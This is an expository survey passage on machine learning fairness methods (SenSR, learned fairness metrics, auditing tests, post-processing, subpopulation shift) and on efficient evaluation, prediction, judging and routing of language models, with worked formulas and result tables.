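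Yurochkin and colleagues first tested SenSR on a network that classifies words as positive or negative. Its inputs are word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a word's meaning. An ordinary network was 95 percent accurate on the test words, but it also gave sentiment scores to people's names, and typical white names scored on average 7.01 log-odds points higher than typical Black names. SenSR, using sensitive directions from a list of about 11,000 New York baby names, reduced this gap to 0.30. The gap between male and female names fell from 5.59 to 0.19, and accuracy fell by only one percentage point.

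The effect carried over to sentences without names. The difference in score between "Let's go get Italian food" and "Let's go get Mexican food" fell from 4.10 to 0.23. A metric fitted to a narrow list of examples can do well on that list but less well elsewhere. When the researchers instead built the metric from the 94 names in the test itself, the race and gender gaps shrank further, to 0.11 and 0.04, but the difference between the two food sentences was 1.11.

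The second test used Adult, a standard data set with records of about 45,000 people. The task was to predict whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on higher earners and on lower earners. The next two columns show how often the prediction stayed the same when the researchers changed only the stated trait. The last column shows the difference between the sexes in how often the model correctly identified each income class.

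| Method | Balanced accuracy | Same for husband and wife | Same for any sex and race | Gap between sexes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 82.9% | 84.8% | 86.5% | 0.179 |
| Deleting sensitive directions | 82.7% | 86.8% | 100% | 0.145 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.5% | 80.7% | 84.1% | 0.082 |
| SenSR | 78.9% | 93.4% | 98.4% | 0.068 |

Deleting the sensitive directions from the data made predictions independent of recorded sex and race, but barely made them more consistent when "husband" was changed to "wife". Adversarial debiasing, a group-fairness method, halved the gap between the sexes but treated individuals less consistently than the ordinary network. SenSR did well on both kinds of measure but lowered balanced accuracy by four points. Accuracy here is measured against recorded incomes, which include any unfairness in past pay.

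### Learning the metric from examples

Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, tried to make metrics easier to obtain. They assume that people agree more than they disagree about what is fair, so a metric can at least capture the cases on which they agree. Their first method, FACE, takes groups of comparable examples and builds a metric that ignores the main variation within each group. Their second, EXPLORE, takes pairs that people have marked as comparable or not and fits a metric under which the probability of a "comparable" verdict is 2/(1 + eᵈ), where d is the squared distance between the pair. The probability is 1 at d = 0 and about 0.54 at d = 1.

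They tested both methods on word embeddings, looking for associations such as European American names with pleasant words. With each method, five of seven racist, sexist or ageist associations were no longer statistically significant. Two earlier debiasing methods removed none. The harmless associations in the test, such as flowers with pleasantness, remained, but so did the link between male terms and mathematics under both methods.

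FACE works best when the members of each group differ only in sensitive ways. If they also differ in relevant ways, the learned metric ignores some of those differences too, and more data won't correct the error. The paper bounds this error by 1/(r − 1), where r is the ratio of sensitive variation to all other variation. At r = 5 the bound is 0.25, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible error. EXPLORE takes less advantage of large groups but works better when their members also differ in relevant ways.

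Learned metrics address part of Fleisher's objection, because experts do not have to write down a formula and random disagreement among judges averages out. But as Fleisher points out, prejudice that the judges share does not average out, so asking more judges would only reproduce it more precisely. Wang, Grgic-Hlaca and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data with Human Supervision*, considered learning a metric from people's existing ratings of individuals, which may be easier to collect than new comparisons but may also contain old prejudices.

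Someone still has to choose the examples. Mukherjee and colleagues treated all first names as comparable, which few people would dispute. For the income task, they treated two people as comparable if they were of opposite sex and in the same income bracket, and as incomparable if their brackets differed. Under that rule, a woman earning $45,000 is incomparable to an equally qualified man whose employer pays him $55,000, although a fair metric should catch cases like theirs. Fleisher recommends using group criteria alongside individual ones, since group statistics can expose a bias in the metric.

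### Testing a finished model and correcting its answers

Maity, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical inference for individual fairness*, turned SenSR's search into a statistical test. For each person in an audit sample, the auditor searches for a comparable hypothetical person and divides the model's loss on that person by its loss on the original. A ratio near 1 means that the search found little unfairness. The auditor then computes

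T = S − 1.645 V/√n

where S is the average ratio, V its standard deviation and n the number of people. This is a lower confidence limit, and the test declares the model unfair if T exceeds 1.25. The threshold adapts a rule in US employment law under which each group's selection rate must be at least four-fifths of the highest group's. Suppose the average ratio is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 2. With 400 people, T is 1.34 and the model fails. With 100 people, T is 1.17 and the evidence is too weak to say.

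On the income data, the test rejected an ordinary network in all ten runs, with an average T of 3.68, and never rejected SenSR, whose average was 1.02. A method that enforces group fairness brought one measure of the gap between the sexes almost to zero but raised T to 5.71. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that individual and group fairness do not fundamentally conflict. The experiment is compatible with that view, since SenSR improved on the ordinary network by both standards.

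The test limits the chance of wrongly calling a model unfair, but a pass is weaker evidence than a failure. A search that stops too early can miss unfairness, and the SenSR model had been trained against much the same search with a similar metric. In simulations, the test also rejected some fair models when the metric was slightly wrong. The search needs access to the model's inner workings, so it suits a company's own auditors better than outsiders.

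Petersen, Yurochkin and colleagues (2021), in *Post-processing for Individual Fairness*, correct a model's outputs without retraining it. They link similar people in a network and replace the original scores ŷ with new scores f that minimise

Σᵢ (fᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + (λ/2) Σᵢ≠ⱼ Wᵢⱼ (fᵢ − fⱼ)²

The first term keeps the new scores close to the old ones, and the second pulls similar people's scores together, with Wᵢⱼ measuring how similar two people are. If two applicants have scores of 0.9 and 0.7, and W and λ are both 1, their new scores are about 0.83 and 0.77. Dissimilar people have no direct link, so the method enforces fairness only locally. This preserves more accuracy than applying the 2012 rule to every pair, and it is much faster. On a small test, the new method took less than a tenth of a second, compared with seven minutes for the all-pairs approach.

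The researchers then applied it to BERT, a language model from 2018. When BERT guessed people's occupations from their biographies, the share of answers that stayed the same after gendered names and pronouns were swapped rose from 94.2 to 98.8 percent, while accuracy fell from 84.6 to 83.4 percent. When it identified toxic comments, the share of answers that stayed the same across 50 identity words, such as "gay" and "muslim", rose from 61.4 to 84.4 percent, with almost no loss of accuracy. Petersen and colleagues warn that satisfying a mathematical definition doesn't guarantee fairness from the user's point of view. IBM's fairness toolkit, AIF360, includes the group's algorithms.

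### When a fairness constraint helps accuracy

All these experiments measured accuracy on people much like those in the training data. Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, asked what happens when the mix of groups changes. In their version of subpopulation shift, each group's share of the population may change, but any given model's average loss within each group stays the same. This resembles label shift, with group membership in place of the outcome. They studied group fairness, which in its simplest form is a training constraint that requires equal average loss in every group.

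Suppose there are two groups. Without the constraint, training produces a model with loss R₁ on the majority and a higher loss R₀ on the minority. With the constraint, it produces a model with the same loss R_F on both. If p is the majority's share of the population in use, the constraint improves overall performance when

p < (R₀ − R_F) / (R₀ − R₁)

Suppose the unconstrained model has a loss of 0.10 on the majority and 0.30 on the minority, while the constrained model has a loss of 0.18 on both. The threshold is then 0.6, the majority's share of the population at which the two models have the same overall loss. If the majority makes up 80 percent of the people on whom the model is used, the constraint raises the overall loss from 0.14 to 0.18. If the two groups are equal in size, it lowers the loss from 0.20 to 0.18. A constraint that reduces accuracy in one population can therefore improve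 it if the population changes enough.

A more detailed constraint may not help, even when the best possible model for the new population is itself fair. Equalised odds, a widely used standard, compares groups separately for each true outcome. Among borrowers who repaid their loans, for instance, the error rate must be the same in both groups. In the made-up case below, models A and B satisfy this standard and model C doesn't. The last three columns give error rates.

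| Borrowers | Share in training | Share in use | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, repaid | 70% | 25% | 5% | 20% | 2% |
| Minority, repaid | 10% | 25% | 5% | 20% | 30% |
| Majority, defaulted | 10% | 25% | 40% | 20% | 25% |
| Minority, defaulted | 10% | 25% | 40% | 20% | 28% |
| All, in training | | | 12% | 20% | 9.7% |
| All, in use | | | 22.5% | 20% | 21.3% |

B performs best in deployment, and it is fair. But training with the fairness constraint selects A, because A does better than B on the training data. Training without the constraint selects C, which makes fewer errors than A in deployment, so the constraint has made things worse. The training data contain too many borrowers who repaid, and the constraint cannot correct for that.

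Maity and colleagues worked out exactly when constrained training finds the best model for the new population, assuming that this model is fair. They split the difference between the two populations into two parts. The constraint cancels one part, however large. The other must be small enough not to change which model is best. An equalised-odds constraint is guaranteed to succeed if the share of each outcome stays the same and only the mix of groups within each outcome changes. In the loan example, the share of borrowers who repaid falls from 80 to 50 percent, so that guarantee doesn't apply. The simpler constraint of equal loss across groups works for any change in the groups' shares, again provided that the best model is fair.

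They tested this on COMPAS, a data set about whether criminal defendants reoffend. On a population with equal numbers from four groups defined by sex and race, the constrained model was 65.2 percent accurate and the unconstrained model was 63.4 percent accurate. On a population like the training data, the unconstrained model was slightly more accurate, at 66.8 percent compared with 66.0. These results support Sun's view that fairness can improve performance on unfamiliar data, but the gain is modest and the conditions were favourable. The researchers made the balanced population by resampling the same data, which kept the relation between features and outcomes fixed within each subgroup, whereas a real change of population could alter that relation too.

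The paper proposes choosing among definitions of fairness on purely statistical grounds, by preferring the one that improves performance in the population where the model will be used. This avoids some of the dispute over definitions, but someone still has to specify that population. Treating four groups as equal in size, as in the COMPAS test, is partly a judgement about whom the model should serve.

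Another remedy is to change the mix of the training data. Earlier research had found that once a model is large enough to fit its training data perfectly, making it even larger can increase its errors on minority groups, because it learns misleading correlations. Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, studied a simple regression model with two groups and found that making the model larger generally improved or stabilised its performance on the minority. They also proved that, for such large models, discarding some of the majority's data improves performance on the minority.

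## Measuring language models cheaply and choosing among them

Researchers have to test a language model to find out how it behaves in a new setting, and testing is expensive. They compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, and a large benchmark has tens of thousands. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) reports that running one model on HELM, a widely used collection of benchmarks, took more than 4,000 hours of processor time, or cost more than $10,000 in fees for a commercial model. Developers also repeat such tests many times while training a model.

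One run may not be enough either, because scores depend on how the questions are worded and laid out. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier experiments in which small format changes moved accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. Sun co-authored both papers and lists them among his representative work on AI evaluation and safety.

### A hundred questions instead of 14,000

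*tinyBenchmarks* treats language models as test-takers and applies item response theory to them. Designers of exams such as the GRE and the SAT use this statistical model to estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together.

The researchers began with public records of which questions 395 earlier models had answered correctly. One of the benchmarks was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. To the records of three-quarters of the models, they fitted the formula

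P(model l answers question i correctly) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢ·θₗ + βᵢ))

Here θₗ is a short list of the model's abilities, αᵢ measures how much the question draws on each one, and βᵢ is the question's difficulty. The fitting procedure infers the abilities from the pattern of right and wrong answers, so nobody names them in advance. Suppose there is only one ability, a model has θ = 2, and α is 1 for every question. The model then has a 73 percent chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 1 and a 27 percent chance for one of difficulty 3.

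Next, they grouped questions with similar values of α and β into 100 clusters and kept the question nearest the centre of each cluster. They weighted each of these questions by its cluster's share of the 14,000, so a question from a cluster of 280 has a weight of 2 percent.

A new model answers only these 100 questions. Its weighted share of correct answers is already an estimate of its full score. The answers also give an estimate of its abilities θ, from which the formula predicts its chance of success on each of the other 13,900 questions. The final estimate combines the two:

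estimate = λ × weighted score + (1 − λ) × filled-in score, with λ = b²/(b² + v)

The filled-in score uses the real answers where they exist and the predicted chances elsewhere. Its typical error on past models is b, and v is the sampling variance of the weighted score. If b is 3 points and the weighted score has a standard error of 2.3 points, λ is 0.63. With more questions, v shrinks and the estimate relies more on the model's actual answers.

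On MMLU the average error was about 2 percentage points, and the error exceeded 4 points for only one model, which had an extremely low score. For comparison, when a model's true accuracy is 70 percent, its score on 100 random questions is off by about 3.7 points on average (a standard error of 4.6 points). Random sampling needed more than 400 questions to do as well.

The method also worked well on 40 models specialised in fields such as biology, finance or code. Choosing questions by the raw pattern of right and wrong answers, without item response theory, worked much worse for those models. Somerstep and colleagues used 100-question benchmarks of this kind to test their pirate-speaking models.

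### When the new model is better than the old ones

All of this assumes that the same questions are hard for a new model as for the old ones. Maia Polo and colleagues warned that the estimates could be wrong for a model that fails easy questions but solves hard ones, or after a rapid rise in capabilities. They recommended refitting the formula and choosing new questions from time to time. When they fitted the method to older models and tested it on those that appeared over the following three months, the errors hardly grew, although newer models on a public leaderboard aren't necessarily more capable.

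A harder test came from Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with records of at least 84 models for each. In one experiment they split the models at random into old and new. In the other, the old models were the worse-scoring half and the new ones were the top 30 percent. These are the average errors, in percentage points, when each new model answered 100 questions:

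| Method | New models like the old | New models better than the old |
|---|---|---|
| Average on random questions | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| *tinyBenchmarks* | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| Regression on random questions | 2.1 | 12.1 |
| Prediction with correction | 2.3 | 2.8 |

The regression learns how old models' scores on the random questions relate to their full scores. It did as well as *tinyBenchmarks* on similar models, which suggests that the careful choice of questions matters less than learning from past results. The regression failed badly on better models. *tinyBenchmarks* degraded much less, probably because its estimate keeps some weight on the new model's actual answers, but it still did slightly worse than a plain average. The gap grew with 200 questions, where *tinyBenchmarks* had an error of 2.5 points and the plain average 2.0.

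The last method in the table adapts a technique called augmented inverse propensity weighting. It predicts the new model's result on every question and then uses the questions that the model really answered to correct the prediction:

estimate = average on asked questions + (1 − n/N) × (average prediction for unasked questions − average prediction for asked questions)

Here n is the number of questions asked and N is the number in the benchmark. Suppose a model gets 70 percent of the sampled questions right, while the predictions average 72 percent for those questions and 69 percent for the rest. The sample was probably slightly easier than the rest, so the estimate falls to about 67 percent. If the predictions are 10 points too low everywhere, the error cancels. Poor predictions therefore remove the method's advantage but do not bias the estimate. The gain over random sampling was still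 small for better models.

The saving was also smaller than the MMLU result suggests, even for similar models. Averaged over the 19 benchmarks, 100 questions chosen by *tinyBenchmarks* gave about as accurate an estimate as 200 random ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method beats random sampling with twice the data. This slightly overstates their results, because with 50 questions, three of the methods had lower errors than an average over 100 random questions.

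Their main objection still holds. Refitting on recent models, as *tinyBenchmarks* recommends, helps measure the next ordinary model but not the first one to surpass all the others, which is usually the one people most want to measure. A larger random sample is safer for such a model. The short benchmark is still useful for routine work, such as comparing many similar versions of a model during development.

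*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) estimates how reliable predicted scores are on 133 benchmarks, partly from how much different predictors disagree.

*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) presents a method for predicting benchmark results from stored answers, even when the earlier models answered different questions. It includes a proof that the method needs no more new answers than methods limited to questions the models have in common.

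### Predicting a model before anyone trains it

Developers would also like to know how a large model will perform before they pay to train it. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, predict this from smaller models in the same family, such as the Llama 3 series. They assume that a few hidden skills determine scores on many benchmarks, and that each skill grows with the model's size s and the amount of training text t:

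skill = a + b₁ log s + b₂ log t + b₃ (log s)(log t)

Only the number a differs between families, so one small model from a new family can be enough to estimate that family's a. This number measures how efficiently a family turns computing power into skill, which depends on things like data quality.

The researchers fitted this to 12 benchmarks and 30 families. Using only the smallest model in a family, they often predicted the performance of its larger models with less error than earlier methods did. Three skills worked best, and the researchers named them reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. Reasoning depended mainly on model size, while knowledge depended strongly on both size and training text. The names are interpretations, and when the researchers used four skills, the instruction-following skill no longer had a clear meaning.

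Sloth is designed to extrapolate from small models to large ones, so the objection of Zhang and colleagues applies to it in principle, although they did not test it. Its explicit assumption about growth gives it some basis for extrapolating. But its most flexible version uses neural networks to turn skills into scores, and Maia Polo and colleagues acknowledge that these networks are not guaranteed to work for a model very different from those already seen.

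### Different wordings and different judges

Testing 100 wordings of the instructions on all of MMLU would take 1.4 million answers. The multi-prompt paper's method, PromptEval, estimates the whole spread of scores from a small fraction of them. It uses item response theory again, but now each wording takes the place of a test-taker:

P(correct with wording i on question j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ)))

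Here θᵢ measures how well wording i suits the model, and βⱼ is the difficulty of question j. The researchers sample pairs of wordings and questions so that each wording and each question appears about equally often. They fit the formula, use it to estimate the missing results, and compute a score for every wording. The median score describes typical performance. The 95th percentile shows what an expert prompt writer might achieve, and the 5th percentile what an inexperienced user might get.

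If 200 answers are spread over 100 wordings, each wording gets only two, so its plain average can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent. PromptEval avoids this by using answers from all the wordings to learn about each question. It can also use features of the wordings, such as line breaks, to share information between similar ones. Its errors were well below those of plain averaging on three benchmarks. On MMLU, it accurately estimated the spread over 100 wordings with only as many answers as two ordinary runs would take. Usually, 200 answers per task were enough to estimate the median, but the best and worst wordings needed more. Maia Polo and colleagues also proved that the estimated spread converges to the true one as the numbers of wordings and questions grow, if the formula is right.

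They then measured how much wording matters for 15 open models. It made little difference to scores over all of MMLU, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first whatever the wording. But within a single subject, the gap between a model's best and worst wording was typically around 10 points. No wording was consistently best across models, so a leaderboard that uses only one may favour some models by accident.

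Wording also affects AI judges, the language models that grade other models' answers. When the team gave GPT-4o-mini 100 versions of its grading instructions, the ranking of four similar models changed in 36 percent of the versions.

An AI judge may also have different tastes from people. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, describe the difference as

judge's score = β × human score + γ·X

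where X lists features of the answer, such as its length, and γ shows how far each feature moves the judge away from people. Neither score is directly visible. The researchers work out the judge's score from the probability it gives to each possible rating, then use a set of human ratings to estimate β and γ. Even with γ set to zero, corrections based on between 20 and 320 human ratings made the judges more accurate, and their stated probabilities more reliable.

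On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two anonymous models' answers, six AI judges all gave less credit than people did for long and creative answers and more for bold text. Earlier researchers had found that AI judges favour long answers, and some benchmarks correct for this. Maia Polo and colleagues point out that correcting for a preference that people share can move a judge further from human judgments. They found no significant differences between the judges and people on technical questions, but that sample was smaller. The data are observational, so they don't show that adding bold text would raise a judge's score.

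The method adjusts a judge to match whatever standard its users choose, usually human ratings. This helps less on tasks that people cannot grade reliably, which motivate weak-to-strong generalization, because the corrected judge would also reproduce the raters' mistakes.

### Sending each question to the right model

Benchmarks usually reduce thousands of results to one average, but the results also show which model is good at what. Shnitzer, Ou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model Routing with Benchmark Datasets*, used these individual results to build a router, a system that decides which language model should answer a query. For each model, the router finds the five benchmark questions most similar to a new query and checks how many the model answered correctly. It then predicts whether the model will get the new query right, so only the chosen model has to run.

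These predictions are less reliable on a task unlike any in the benchmarks. The researchers therefore estimate p, the chance that a prediction is correct, from the distance between the new task and the benchmark tasks. If S is the share of the task's queries that a model is predicted to get right, its adjusted score is

S × p + (1 − S) × (1 − p)

With S = 0.9, the adjusted score is 0.82 when p is 0.9 but only 0.58 when p is 0.6. When p is 0.5, the predictions are uninformative and every model's adjusted score is 0.5. The router defaults to the model with the best overall average unless it predicts with at least moderate confidence that another will do better.

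The team tested this with 18 open models on 29 datasets from HELM, each time treating one dataset as the new task:

| Way of choosing a model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always Llama 2 70B, the best on average | 0.688 |
| Router without the adjustment | 0.676 |
| Router with the adjustment | 0.694 |
| Router told the true value of p | 0.735 |
| Always the best model for the task | 0.773 |

Without the adjustment, the router did worse than using one model for everything. With it, the router gained 0.6 points, about 7 percent of what a perfect choice would have gained. The predictions were right only 59 percent of the time, which explains much of the shortfall. The router also saved computing power, since the models it chose averaged 50 billion parameters instead of 70 billion. With 2 to 40 labelled examples from the new task, a router limited to models of at most 13 billion parameters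 matched Llama 2 70B.

Wang, Maia Polo and colleagues (2023), in *Fusing Models with Complementary Expertise*, use the outputs of several specialised models, whereas a router uses only the query. Averaging these outputs works badly when only one model is accurate on the subject, and the most confident model may be wrong if the subject is outside its field. The researchers therefore train a small network to combine the outputs. For classification, the network takes all the models' predictions and produces its own. For text, it uses the models' internal representations of the question and their answers to choose one model's answer.

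This can work because a model's output carries information about the field a question belongs to. If the fields differ in how common each label is, as in label shift, the models' predictions will differ between fields too. Wang and colleagues report significant improvements in image and text classification, summarisation and question answering. Because running every model is expensive, they also propose a version that queries the models one at a time. After each answer, it uses similar past cases to decide whether the expected benefit of querying another model justifies the cost, and stops when it doesn't.

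The 2023 results come from models that are now far out of date, and later tests of routers put more weight on cost. *RouterBench* (2024) supplies more than 405,000 recorded answers, each with its quality and price, so researchers can compare routers without running the models again. Its 11 models include GPT-4 and Claude 2. *When is Routing Meaningful?* (2026) still uses these records and compares the full group of 11 with a subset of four chosen to be as different from one another as possible.

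*LLMRouterBench* (2026) brings the comparison closer to current use, with 21 datasets that include software engineering and tasks that require tools. For the strongest models, it measures performance and cost together and leaves out datasets that have become too easy. For small models, it leaves out datasets on which they all do poorly. A router cannot improve accuracy where every model succeeds or every model fails, so its value in 2026 depends on how much the available models still differ in skill or price.
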